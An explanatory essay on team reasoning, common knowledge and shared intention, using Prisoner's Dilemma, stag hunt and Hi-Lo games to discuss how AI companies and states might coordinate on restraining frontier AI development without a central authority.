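# Team reasoning and shared intention: how people can choose together without a central authority, and what this implies for restraint on AI

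## The problem of choosing together when nobody is in charge

In team reasoning, a person asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?", works out which combination of actions would be best for the group, and does her part in it. Gold recounts in *Team Reasoning* that the economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed the theory separately because orthodox game theory could not explain some choices that seem plainly right to most people.

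People have a shared intention when they intend to do something together. For example, two friends might plan a trip to Edinburgh, with one looking up the trains and the other buying the tickets. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, contrast this with two people who set out for Edinburgh separately and happen to meet on the train.

Team reasoning and shared intention both apply to a common problem, in which several people would all gain by settling on one combination of actions but nobody can settle it for them. Restraint on AI, meaning slowing, limiting or pausing the development of the most capable AI systems, is a current example. No authority has power over all the companies and states that would have to hold back.

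### What the absence of a central authority leaves in place

A central authority is a body that can decide for the parties, bind them or punish them, such as a court with jurisdiction over two firms in a dispute. Someone who only convenes a meeting or publishes a statement for others to sign is not a central authority, however eminent they are, because they cannot penalize a signatory who later has second thoughts.

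Without a central authority, people can still talk, sign open letters, announce their plans, or make conditional pledges, which are public promises to act if enough others do the same. They can also watch one another and stop cooperating with anyone who lets them down. How much any of this helps depends on what the parties stand to gain and lose, which can be written down compactly using game theory.

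A profile lists one action for each person involved. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which nobody can do better by changing only their own action. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone, because improving on it may require several people to change their actions together.

The other notion needed from the start is common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of students who each come to class knowing that the instructor will be late. They have only mutual knowledge, since each of them knows about the delay but may think that she alone does. If somebody announces the delay to the whole class, it becomes common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This is one reason a public statement can achieve things that many private conversations cannot.

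### Three games

Suppose Ann and Bob fish the same waters. Each can take a moderate catch this season (cooperate) or a large one (defect), and the stock recovers only if enough fish remain. Gold and Sugden give these payoffs over two seasons, with Ann's first in each cell.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Ann defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

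If Bob holds back, Ann gets 4 by overfishing and 3 by holding back. If Bob overfishes, she gets 2 by overfishing and 1 by holding back. Overfishing is therefore better for her whatever Bob does (game theorists call such an action dominant), and the same is true for him. Both overfish and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both held back. Mutual overfishing is the only Nash equilibrium, so even a sincere agreement to hold back leaves each of them with a reason to break it.

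The stag hunt, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau, removes that temptation. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, use a version by the game theorist Robert Aumann:

| Stag hunt | Bob hunts stag | Bob hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
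| **Ann hunts hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Here Ann does best by hunting stag if Bob does too, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but so is both hunting hare. Hunting hare is also much safer, since it always brings at least 7, whereas hunting stag alone brings nothing. With these numbers, Ann should hunt stag only if she is more than seven-eighths sure that Bob will too.

Aumann argued that talking beforehand need not fix this. Whatever Ann plans to do, she wants Bob to hunt stag, because she then gets 9 instead of 0 if she hunts stag, and 8 instead of 7 if she hunts hare. She would therefore promise to hunt stag in either case. Bob can see this from the table, so he learns nothing from her promise. The argument assumes that Ann loses nothing by making or breaking a promise, which is too strong an assumption for people who care about keeping their word or will meet again. Still, the argument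 is a serious difficulty for anyone who hopes that non-binding declarations will be enough.

Hi-Lo takes away the safe option as well. Ann and Bob each choose "high" or "low" and gain only by matching.

| Hi-Lo | Bob chooses high | Bob chooses low |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann chooses high** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann chooses low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The players' interests coincide completely, so nobody can gain by cheating. Choosing low is no safer than choosing high, because a player gets nothing either way if the other chooses differently. Almost everyone who plays the game chooses high, but standard game theory cannot be used to show that they should.

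### Why standard theory cannot recommend "high"

Suppose it is common knowledge that both players are rational and that both have seen the table. Ann's reasoning then runs like this:

1. High is best for her if Bob chooses high (2 against 0), and low is best if Bob chooses low (1 against 0). She needs to predict Bob.
2. Bob is rational, so he will choose high if he expects her to choose high, and low if he expects low. To predict him, she has to know what he expects of her.
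3. Bob forms his expectation by working out what she will do, and he knows that this depends on what she expects of him.
4. What she expects of him is the very thing she was trying to find out.

She can't settle the choice by repeating this circular reasoning. Although 2 is more than 1, "both choose high" and "both choose low" both pass the only test available, which is that each player's action is the best reply to the other's. Karpus and Gold (2016), in *Team Reasoning*, note a third equilibrium, in which both players randomize and pick high only one time in three. It gives each of them an average of two-thirds of a point, less than if both chose low.

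Gold and Colman go through the familiar proposals for solving this problem. One is for Ann, who has no idea what Bob will do, to treat his two options as equally likely, but this leads to a contradiction. High is then worth ½ × 2 = 1 to her and low is worth ½ × 1 = ½, so she chooses high. Bob can follow the same argument, and if it is sound he will choose high for certain, which contradicts the assumption of even odds. Another proposal is that Ann should choose high because it stands out. That may well be part of why people choose it, but it gives Ann a reason to choose high only if she expects Bob to act on it too.

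John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who wrote a standard work on choosing between equilibria, proposed adding an axiom that rational players pick the equilibrium that is better for everyone whenever there is one. This assumes the answer instead of deriving it. They considered the axiom a stopgap, and Harsanyi later dropped it, influenced by Aumann's argument about the stag hunt.

Caring more about each other wouldn't help Ann and Bob either. Their payoffs are equal in every cell, so any weighted average of the two leaves the table unchanged, and two perfect altruists would be as stuck as two egoists. This failure is probably the most instructive, because it suggests that the problem isn't a lack of goodwill.

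Weirich (2007), in *Initiating Coordination*, argues that individual reasoning can solve this problem. He concedes that agents who only compare acts are stuck, but says that ideal agents can also choose which intentions to form. If Ann intends to choose high, she has a reason to choose it, and if Bob can foresee her intention, he has a reason to match it. Ann's intention is then worth forming for its effect on them both, and neither has to reason as a "we". The players must know a fair amount about each other at the outset, though, and Weirich openly assumes this knowledge without explaining how they get it. The solution seems incomplete, because how Ann can foresee what Bob will settle on was a large part of the puzzle. It does show that the failure lies in a particular theory of rational choice, and perhaps not in individual rationality as such. Bacharach (2006), in *The Hi-Lo Paradox*,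 took the puzzle as the starting point for his own theory.

### Which game restraint on AI resembles

Each AI company or leading state may prefer that all slow down rather than all race, but fear slowing alone because a rival that carries on could gain a commercial or military lead. Advocates of racing tend to see this as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the rival does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out that view in order to reject it. Whether the view is right depends on what the parties believe about the danger and the value of winning. Depending on those beliefs, the choice may be a Prisoner's Dilemma or a stag hunt, or some parties may not want restraint at all.

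The game theorist Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, shows this with very little machinery. Two players decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI system builds a better successor, which builds a better one in turn. Starting it brings a benefit of 1 to whoever does so and expected damage of *r* to both players. Conitzer considers two extremes. In one, two such processes are twice as dangerous as one. In the other, the second adds no danger, because either the technology ruins everyone or it ruins no one. He works through a few values of *r*, and his formulas give the general pattern:

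| Expected damage *r* | Dangers add up | Dangers do not add up |
|---|---|---|
| Below ½ | Both gain by going ahead | Both gain by going ahead |
| Between ½ and 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Both gain by going ahead |
| Above 1 | Each holds back unprompted | Stag hunt |

The Prisoner's Dilemma is only one of the six cells. Conitzer thinks the truth about the dangers lies somewhere between his extremes, and he finds the stag hunt closer to an argument people do give for going ahead, that the other side will do it anyway, so the risk is there regardless and one might as well have the benefits. He compares it to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other loses nothing further by lighting some too, so both lighting candles is an equilibrium, though a crazy one. They could have reached it through a habit formed when the candles were small.

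It also matters what "restraint" would consist of. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. Exactly one will be first to reach artificial general intelligence, AI that can replace people in most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. Suppose arriving first is worth 10 and second 2, and a country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a one in four chance of winning. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chances from a half to three-quarters, which is worth an extra 2. The countries are in a Prisoner's Dilemma if the shared damage from acceleration is less than 2, and in a stag hunt if it is more.

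*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, models a pause in which nobody builds anything. The game becomes a stag hunt once the probability of doom is high enough, and the threshold is 10 per cent for a party that thinks doom is nine times as bad as victory is good. How bad it would be to lose to the rival doesn't affect this threshold, because a party deciding whether to break a pause that everyone observes has no rival ahead of it. But the fear of losing makes it worse to pause alone, so a party would want more confidence that the other side will pause before doing so itself. In the RAND model, by contrast, the gap between first and second place is itself a reason for a country to defect, because a slower race still has a winner.

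Some parties may not want restraint even on reflection. Game theorists call a game Deadlock when each player prefers to defect and both prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which every round has this form, with each player getting 2 points if both are reckless and 1 if both are cautious. Players who looked only one round ahead would therefore see no reason for joint caution. Over the whole race, though, each player gets 59 points if both are always cautious, and an average of 68 times the chance of escaping ruin if both are always reckless, so caution is better for both once the risk of ruin passes about 13 per cent.

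The parties may also differ. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models a leading state and a lagging one, and assumes that a winner who raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI. The simplest case is one where the two states are level, the winner takes everything, and there is little doubt about who can succeed. In this case, it is worthwhile to answer a pause with a pause if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Pausing while the rival races is worthwhile only if that ratio is above about 8.9. Between those two ratios, the states are effectively in a stag hunt. When the gap between the states is wide enough, under some conditions the leader prefers to pause and the laggard prefers to race, and then no amount of trust will produce a joint pause.

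*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes to the much bleaker conclusion that a greater shared danger widens the range of conditions in which rational players rush ahead. If the second player faces the same chance of total loss whatever it does, waiting does not protect it. This reasoning seems correct for a party that takes its rival's deployment as given, and Conitzer's neighbours are in the same position once one of them has lit a candle. The paper appears to leave open what a party should do if it has good reason to expect its rival to hold back.

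These are all two-player models with assumed payoffs, so they cannot establish which game the real parties are in. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and government summits since 2023 as signs that people increasingly see loss of control as costly. That is some evidence of how opinion is moving, but the thresholds concern what the people who run companies and states believe. Private belief is also not enough. Two leaders could each think the danger serious enough to make the game a stag hunt and still race, because neither knows that the other thinks so.

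## How team reasoning selects a joint option

The idea that people in a game like Hi-Lo should ask what "we" should do predates Bacharach and Sugden. The philosopher David Hodgson used the game in 1967 in an argument about utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about the greatest overall good. Act utilitarians apply this test to each act separately, while rule utilitarians follow the rules that would do the most good if everybody followed them. Hodgson argued that rule utilitarianism does not reduce to act utilitarianism. In Hi-Lo, two act utilitarians are as stuck as Ann and Bob, because choosing high does good only if the other person chooses it too, whereas rule utilitarians can follow "everyone choose high", which is plainly the best rule.

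Gold and Sugden (2007) trace the idea's later development in *Theories of Team Agency*. Donald Regan proposed in 1980 that each person should cooperate with whoever else is cooperating, to produce the best consequences they can given what everyone else does. Susan Hurley went further in 1989, arguing that a person should consider the possible "units of agency", such as herself alone or a group she belongs to, and ask which of them should exist. These writers held that reason or morality requires people to think as a group. Sugden (from 1993) and Bacharach (in a 1999 paper and a book published in 2006, after his death) developed group thinking into a theory of how people play games.

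Decision theorists largely ignored team reasoning. Gold and Sugden think these theorists suspected that it was either ordinary individual reasoning with unusual preferences or not really reasoning at all. In response, Gold and Sugden wrote the reasoning out as numbered premises and a conclusion, so that anyone who objects has to say which step is wrong.

### From "I should" to "we should"

An argument in ordinary logic is valid if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are. Practical reasoning ends in a choice, so it needs a different test. Gold and Sugden take theirs from Bacharach: a way of reasoning is valid for a class of games if it leads only to choices that tend to bring success, as measured by the payoffs. Reasoning of this kind is called instrumental, because it takes the aim as given and works out how to achieve it. Here is a simple individual case:

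1. My only options are left and right.
2. Going left would lead to outcome O1.
3. Going right would lead to outcome O2.
4. I prefer O1 to O2.

*Conclusion: I should choose left.*

The first premise rules out a third option that might be better than both. The second and third state what I am choosing between, and the fourth states my aim.

This schema is valid, but Ann cannot use it in Hi-Lo because she lacks the two middle premises. The result of choosing high or low depends on what Bob chooses, which she has no way to predict.

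Gold and Sugden then write the same argument with "we" in place of "I". Each pair gives my action first and yours second.

1. Our only options are the pairs (left, left), (left, right), (right, left) and (right, right).
2. The pair (left, left) would lead to outcome O1.
3. The pair (left, right) would lead to outcome O2.
4. The pair (right, left) would lead to outcome O3.
5. The pair (right, right) would lead to outcome O4.
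6. We prefer O1 to each of the other three outcomes.

*Conclusion: We should choose (left, left).*

The premises are needed for the same reasons as before. The list must include all four pairs because a missing one might be the best, and we could not rank a pair without knowing its outcome and what we want. But each option now includes Bob's action as well as Ann's, so the table alone shows each option's outcome. Ann can see that (high, high) gives them 2 each without predicting what Bob will do.

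Gold and Sugden think the only reason to accept the first argument and reject the second would be that groups cannot be agents. One version of this objection is that wanting and choosing happen in individual minds, so "we want" is mysterious. They answer it by restating the "we" argument as one that a single person can work through, as the next schemas do. Another version is that group agents do not exist. The philosophers Carol Rovane and Philip Pettit have argued that a group can be an agent if it can form judgments and keep them consistent. Gold and Sugden do not need groups to meet this standard. Two strangers pushing a car would not meet it, but each of them can still ask what the two of them should do.

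### Simple team reasoning

The next schema makes explicit who the group is and how its members think of it. S is the set of people involved, A is a profile, and U is the team objective, which measures how good each outcome is for the group.

1. Together we make up S.
2. Every one of us identifies with S.
3. We all want U to be as high as possible.
4. A is the only profile that makes U as high as possible.

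*Conclusion: Each of us should do her part in A.*

In this sense, people identify with a group when they think of it as a single agent pursuing a single objective. Gold and Sugden suggest imagining an open meeting where someone announces each premise, and then the conclusion, and everyone present acknowledges each one. The premises are common knowledge because everyone hears the others agree.

If S has only one member, "we" becomes "I" and the schema describes a person deciding for herself. Individual reasoning is therefore team reasoning in a team of one, which is the only size of team that standard game theory allows.

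Most people who need to coordinate have not held such a meeting. The core of the theory is the version for a member thinking on her own, which has to state the common knowledge explicitly. Its conclusion is "I should do my part in A".

| Premise | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| I am a member of S. | A gives me nothing to do. |
| It is common knowledge in S that each member identifies with S. | Some members may be choosing for themselves, so I cannot count on them to do their parts. |
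| It is common knowledge in S that each member wants U to be as high as possible. | Members may think of themselves as a team but work towards different ends. |
| It is common knowledge in S that A alone makes U as high as possible. | Members may disagree about which profile is best, or two profiles may tie and each member may pick a different one. |

Ties are a limitation. If two friends have lost each other in a town with two equally good meeting places, the last premise is false and they can conclude nothing. Gold and Sugden leave open what team reasoners should do in that case.

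The premises require common knowledge because members who each know the facts may still doubt that the others know them. Suppose Ann and Bob both identify with the pair and each knows that the other does, but Bob thinks Ann may be unsure about him. He then has to allow that she may not expect him to do his part, and so may not do hers. He can't complete the reasoning, even though Ann does in fact know that he identifies with the pair. If Ann suspects that Bob has this doubt, she can't complete it either. Common knowledge is a demanding requirement for a real group, and both Bacharach and Regan worked out what team reasoners should do when only some people think as a team.

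When the premises do hold, team reasoning leads Ann to the unconditional conclusion "I should choose high". With standard reasoning, she can conclude only "if I expect Bob to choose high, I should choose high". She can then predict what Bob will do, because he has the same premises and can draw the same conclusion. In standard theory, she would need this prediction before she could decide what to do herself.

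### Hi-Lo, the stag hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma

To apply the schema to a game, one has to decide what U is. This is difficult in general but easy in Hi-Lo, because Ann and Bob always get the same payoff and it is natural to let U be that payoff. (High, high) is the only profile with the highest value of U, and Ann's part in it is to choose high.

Gold (2014), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, applies the same reasoning to the stag hunt. If U is the average payoff, then in Aumann's version it is 9 when both hunt stag, 7 when both hunt hare and 4 when they split, so both should hunt stag. Harsanyi and Selten had to add this result as an axiom, and Gold points out that team reasoning explains why rational players would act on it. Hunting stag alone is still dangerous, though. Ann no longer has to ask whether she is seven-eighths sure that Bob will hunt stag, because the schema's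 premises include common knowledge that he thinks as part of the team, but she can't use the schema if she doubts that.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Gold and Sugden use these numbers:

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **Ann defects** | 10, 0 | 6, 6 |

If U is again the average, it is 8 when both cooperate, 6 when both defect and 5 when only one cooperates. Mutual cooperation is best for the pair, so each should cooperate. Harsanyi and Selten's axiom cannot give this answer, because it applies only to choices between equilibria, and mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium here.

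The result holds only if the gain from exploiting the other player is not too large. Gold and Sugden follow the usual definition of the game, which requires mutual cooperation to give each player more than the average of the exploiter's and the victim's payoffs. Here mutual cooperation gives each player 8, and that average is 5. If defecting on a cooperator brought 20, the average would be 10, and the pair would do best if one player exploited the other. Either player could be the exploiter, so two profiles would tie and the schema would not select either.

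### Why altruism is not enough

A natural reaction is that team reasoning is just altruism. If Ann cares about how well she and Bob do on average, it seems that she already has a reason to cooperate. Gold and Sugden's numbers show why this may not be enough. Suppose that Ann and Bob both want the average to be as high as possible, but each still decides as an individual. They are then playing this game:

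| Both care about the average | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 8, 8 | 5, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 5 | 6, 6 |

Ann should cooperate if Bob cooperates, because 8 is more than 5, and defect if he defects, because 6 is more than 5. Cooperating alone would lower her payoff by 6 and raise Bob's by only 4, so even an altruist would consider it a wasteful sacrifice. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

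This game is Hi-Lo again. As Gold and Colman explain, adding or subtracting the same amount from every payoff makes no strategic difference. Subtracting 5 leaves 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect and 0 if they differ. Ann should cooperate if she thinks there is more than a one in four chance that Bob will, but she can't get this belief from the payoff table, for the same reason as before. Perfect altruism has therefore moved Ann and Bob from a game where individual reasoning leads to a bad outcome to one where it doesn't determine what they should do.

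Altruism does better in some other Prisoner's Dilemmas. In the fishing game from the previous section, if Bob overfishes, Ann loses 1 by holding back and Bob gains 2. The average rises from 2 to 2.5, so an altruist would hold back regardless of what she expected Bob to do, and altruism alone would be enough. This depends on whether a player who cooperates alone gives the other more than she loses. Gold says that theories which change the payoffs leave mutual defection as an equilibrium. The fishing game suggests that this is too strong as a general rule, though she is right that the result is often a Hi-Lo.

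Economists have also proposed more complicated motives. In one group of theories, people dislike being better or worse off than others. In another, due to Matthew Rabin, they like to help people who mean them well and harm people who mean them ill. Either motive might explain some cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but Gold and Sugden show that neither explains why players choose high in Hi-Lo. The players always get equal amounts, so there is no inequality to dislike. If both choose low, each is doing as much for the other as the other's choice allows, so each is already returning the other's kindness and has no reason to switch.

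Team reasoning changes the payoffs too, since Ann now ranks outcomes by U. But it also changes the unit of agency, the agent whose choice the reasoning is about. An altruist takes Bob's action as fixed, or guesses at it, and compares the two cells she can then reach, whereas a team reasoner compares all four cells and picks one. Gold and Sugden argue that in games like these, changing the payoffs does not settle which option to choose unless the unit of agency also changes.

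### Binmore's objection

Many game theorists think it is a mistake to say that a rational person could cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Gold and Sugden give the example of the economist Ken Binmore, who wrote in a 1994 book that one can reach this conclusion only by "a wrong analysis of the wrong game".

Binmore's argument depends on his view that payoffs represent whatever actually governs a person's choices, rather than sums of money or years in prison. If the table gives Ann 10 for defecting and 8 for cooperating when Bob cooperates, that means she would defect if she knew he was going to cooperate. If it gives her 6 for defecting and 0 for cooperating when he defects, that means she would also defect if she knew he was going to defect. Bob must do one or the other, so Ann will defect. If she cooperates after all, whoever drew up the table got her payoffs wrong. Perhaps she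 cares about Bob, or about keeping her word, and the table should have included this from the start.

Gold and Sugden agree that payoffs describe what people are trying to achieve, and that defecting is the only rational choice for a player who sees the game as a problem "for me". But they reject the unstated assumption that the agent must be an individual. They read the table as showing what Ann wants to achieve *if* she takes herself to be an individual agent. If she sees the game as a problem "for us", what matters is what she wants as a member of the pair, which may be different.

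Binmore could reply that this concedes his point. If Ann chooses according to U rather than the numbers in the original table, then by his definition she was never in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The disagreement about that game may be partly about words, and Gold and Sugden themselves allow that their explanation depends, in a sense, on changing the payoffs. Hi-Lo is a harder case for Binmore. He advises finding the correct payoffs and then applying standard theory, but in Hi-Lo the payoffs may be exactly right and standard theory still does not recommend high. The case for changing the unit of agency therefore seems to rest mainly on Hi-Lo, with its application to the Prisoner's Dilemma being an extension.

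### Why Ann cannot reason both ways at once

Accepting both kinds of reasoning seems to lead to a contradiction. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ann and Bob can each reason as an individual and conclude "I should defect". Each can also reason as a member of the pair and conclude "we should not both defect". If both arguments are valid, Ann and Bob seem to have proved both that they should both defect and that they should not.

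Gold and Sugden answer that the two arguments start from incompatible premises. In the first, Ann is an agent with her own aims and Bob's behaviour is part of her circumstances, while in the second, Ann and Bob together are the agent. Because Ann can't assume both premises at once, she can't draw both conclusions.

Ann can still feel torn between the two points of view. Gold and Sugden accept that people may feel this conflict, but they say that instrumental reasoning cannot settle it. They compare her to someone who is drawn to two options and can't work out which she prefers. Such a person can use instrumental reasoning to work out how to get what she wants, but only once she knows what that is. In the same way, Ann has to know whose aims she is pursuing before she can work out how to achieve them. How people come to see themselves as part of a team is therefore a separate question, on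 which Bacharach and Sugden disagree.

### Reasoning without deliberation

These premises may look too elaborate to describe what people really do. Some philosophers have objected that people often act together spontaneously, without any reasoning. For example, two drivers who have to let an ambulance past on a narrow road may pull over to the same side within a second or two, without first working through premises about common knowledge.

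Gold replies that the objection takes "reasoning" to mean conscious deliberation, as philosophers often do. Economists usually mean only a reconstruction of how a person's choice makes sense given what she wants and believes. Gold also borrows a distinction from David Marr, who studied vision. One can describe a system's goal and why its output makes sense, or the procedure it follows, or how the brain carries out that procedure. Team reasoning is a description of the first kind. The drivers may be relying on a habit or a rule of thumb, and the theory would still explain why it is a good one. Bacharach similarly did not expect people to be able to identify the principles behind their own conclusions, even when those principles were sound.

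The same goes for U. The philosopher Raimo Tuomela objected that Gold and Sugden's groups can only aim to maximize collective utility, which most people who work together are not trying to do. Gold answers that almost any purposeful choice can be written as maximizing something. For a group that wants to save a fishery, U is higher when there are more fish, and the members don't need to think in terms of utility.

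If the reasoning need not be conscious, though, it is harder to tell whether people are using it. Gold and Sugden describe two pairs who both choose high in Hi-Lo. In one pair, each player guesses that the other is equally likely to choose either option, and picks high because it has the higher average payoff. In the other, both players think of themselves as a team and do their parts in the best combination of choices. Only the second pair is using team reasoning, but an observer who saw only their choices could not tell the pairs apart.

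## What the team aims at and why anyone would join it

Team reasoning requires that the members all want to maximize the same U and all think of themselves as a team, but it cannot establish either premise. In the games so far, U was easy to choose because one outcome looked best on any sensible measure. When people have different amounts at stake, different outcomes can be best on different measures, and anyone who would lose out may well ask why she should think of herself as part of the team.

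### Adding up gains or sharing them

Bacharach's minimum standard for U is that the team should rank one outcome above another if at least one member does better in it and none does worse. Economists say that the first outcome Pareto-dominates the second. Gold observes that this standard is enough for games like Hi-Lo, where everyone's interests coincide. It can't rank two outcomes when members disagree about which is better for them.

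Many papers on team reasoning take the team's objective to be the average of its members' payoffs. In a group of fixed size, the outcome with the highest average also has the highest total, so such a team is in effect utilitarian. It will sacrifice one member whenever the others gain more in total than she loses. Gold points out that this lets the theory explain why some people become martyrs for their group. This objective is also open to John Rawls's complaint that utilitarianism neglects the separateness of persons, since a gain to Ann does not compensate Bob for his loss.

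Sugden instead sees team reasoning as cooperation for mutual advantage. He measures a person's advantage relative to the payoff she can guarantee herself whatever the others do, which game theorists call her maximin payoff. A combination of strategies is mutually beneficial if it gives everyone more than this and the gain depends on everyone taking part.

Karpus and Gold compare the two objectives in a lopsided Prisoner's Dilemma. In terms of the fishing story, suppose Ann has a much bigger boat than Bob, so she gains more than he would by overfishing while the other holds back. Either can guarantee a payoff of 1 by overfishing.

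| Ann, Bob | Payoffs | Average | Gain over what each can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 2, 2 | 2 | +1, +1 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 3 | 1.5 | −1, +2 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 2.5 | +4, −1 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 |

The average is highest when Ann overfishes and Bob holds back. Mutual advantage rules this out, because Bob gets nothing when he could have had 1 without cooperating. Only mutual cooperation leaves both with more than they could guarantee alone, so it is the only profile a team with Sugden's objective could choose.

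Sugden's condition can leave more than one profile. In Hi-Lo, neither player can guarantee more than 0 alone, so both choosing low counts as mutually beneficial, as does both choosing high. Jurgis Karpus and Mantas Radzvilas therefore have the team maximize mutual benefit, counting only the gain that every member gets. If one player gains 3 and the other gains 2, the mutual benefit is 2, because the extra unit goes to one player alone. On this measure, both choosing high beats both choosing low by 2 to 1, and mutual cooperation wins in the lopsided game.

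Under this measure, gains of 3 and 2 count for no more than gains of 2 and 2, although one player would be better off and neither would be worse off. By itself, then, the measure falls short of Bacharach's minimum standard. One could fix this by using the larger gain to break ties.

A deeper problem with the average is that it requires comparing one person's payoffs with another's. This is fine if the payoffs are sums of money and everyone values money in the same way. But payoffs in game theory usually represent only a person's own preferences, and tripling all of that person's payoffs represents the same preferences. Suppose the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The average is highest when both cooperate. If we triple Ann's payoffs, the team's goal changes even though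 neither player's preferences do, because the average is now 4 when both cooperate and 4.5 when only Ann defects.

Karpus and Radzvilas deal with this by rescaling each player's payoffs so that the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 100. In the lopsided game, mutual cooperation then gives Ann a gain of 20 and Bob a gain of about 33, and is still the best profile. But rescaling also compares people, because it treats the distance between best and worst as equally important for both, even if Bob's livelihood depends on the catch and Ann fishes for fun.

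Bacharach often used the average as an example, but he didn't insist on it. He hypothesized that people who know nothing about each other except the payoffs will build fairness into U, along the lines of John Nash's theory of bargaining. Nash's solution is the outcome with the highest product of the players' gains over what they would get without a deal, so it stays the same whatever scale we use for each person. If Ann and Bob would both overfish without a deal, mutual cooperation has the highest product of the four profiles.

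A payment could sometimes reconcile the two objectives. If the payoffs are money, Ann could overfish alone and give Bob half of her 5, leaving each with 2.5 instead of 2. But with no court to enforce the deal, Bob would have to trust Ann to keep thinking as part of the team once she had the fish.

### Imagining a bargain

Jennifer Misyak, Nick Chater and their colleagues propose that people who think as "we" engage in virtual bargaining. Each person asks what they would all agree to if they could bargain, and if the answer is obvious, they act on it. Gold groups this with mutual advantage, because both require the team's goal to be acceptable to its members as individuals. In the lopsided game, Bob would never agree to hold back while Ann overfished, since he could refuse any deal and still get 1. He would agree that both should hold back, and so would Ann if she saw that this was the best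 she could get.

Virtual bargaining is an appealing account of how people cooperate when they can't talk, but it works less well when there are several plausible bargains. If one outcome gives Ann 10 and Bob 9, and another gives Ann 9 and Bob 10, each might hold out for the better share, and neither can tell from the payoffs who would give way. The imagined bargain may also reproduce the inequalities of a real one, because a person with little to fall back on has to accept worse terms. And Ann can still get 5 by breaking a bargain they have only imagined. Someone who reasons purely as an individual would break it, so virtual bargaining, like the other accounts, needs people who already want to act on the joint answer.

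### When several profiles are equally good

The schema for team reasoning requires a single best profile, so it could not help two friends who had lost each other in a town with two equally good meeting places.

Team reasoners can sometimes avoid a tie between equally good options by choosing a slightly worse one. Karpus and Gold describe a game in which two people each choose one of four options, which they can tell apart only by their payoffs. Matching on any of three options gives them 10 each, matching on the fourth gives them 9 each, and failing to match gives them nothing. If both try for 10, they have to pick blindly among three options and have a one in three chance of matching, for an average of 3⅓ each. Only one option pays 9, so both can identify it and be sure of matching. A team that takes its difficulty in coordinating into account should therefore choose the fourth option,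 unless its members are extremely fond of risk.

When there is no such option, a plan can solve the problem. Suppose the friends had agreed that morning to meet at the station if they got separated. Each friend can now ignore every profile that doesn't fit the plan, which leaves only one, even though the station is no better a meeting place than before. The philosophers Allard Tamminga and Hein Duijf have studied plans like this, which the members of a group design and then publicly adopt. Public adoption helps by making the plan common knowledge. The plan also has to be specific, since "meet at the station or the café" would still leave the friends to choose between the two. Nobody needs to enforce the plan, because neither friend gains by going somewhere else.

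Some ties are harder to handle, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma where defecting on a cooperator brings 20. The average payoff is highest when one player exploits the other, no matter which. They could adopt a plan to toss a coin for who does so. Before the toss, this suits them both, since each can expect 10 instead of the 8 they would get by both cooperating. But if Bob loses, the plan requires him to cooperate and get 0 when he could defect and get 6. He knows what the team needs from him, but he has a strong reason to stop thinking of himself as a member.

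### Coming to see a problem as "ours"

Bacharach thought that people do not decide to identify with a team. Whether Ann identifies with a group depends on her frame, the set of concepts she uses when she thinks about her situation, and she can reason as part of a team only if "we" is among them. Gold and Sugden report that he often compared this to the drawing of a duck that can also be seen as a rabbit, which people see one way or the other without weighing up reasons for doing so.

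Bacharach thought that some features of a game make the "we" frame more likely. One is what he called strong interdependence, which roughly means that some equilibrium of the game is worse for everyone than another possible outcome. In Hi-Lo, for example, the players could get stuck at low when high would be better for both. The chance of being double-crossed discourages the "we" frame. It exists when a player can gain by deserting a partner who is doing her part, and a person who notices this may start to think of the other player as an opponent. Hi-Lo offers a common gain with no temptation to double-cross, so Bacharach expected it to prompt the "we" frame quite reliably. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both features, and he expected people to see it sometimes as "our" problem and sometimes as "mine". Alessandra Smerilli later built a model in which the possibility of double-crossing makes players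 go back and forth between the two frames.

By the same reasoning, the stag hunt should prompt the "we" frame more readily than the Prisoner's Dilemma, because nobody gains by deserting a partner who is hunting stag. If Bacharach is right, people facing a problem such as restraint on AI may find it easier to think as a team if they see it as a stag hunt.

Circumstances outside the payoff table also matter. Bacharach drew on social psychology research suggesting that people identify with a group more easily if they belong to the same social category, share a common fate or meet face to face.

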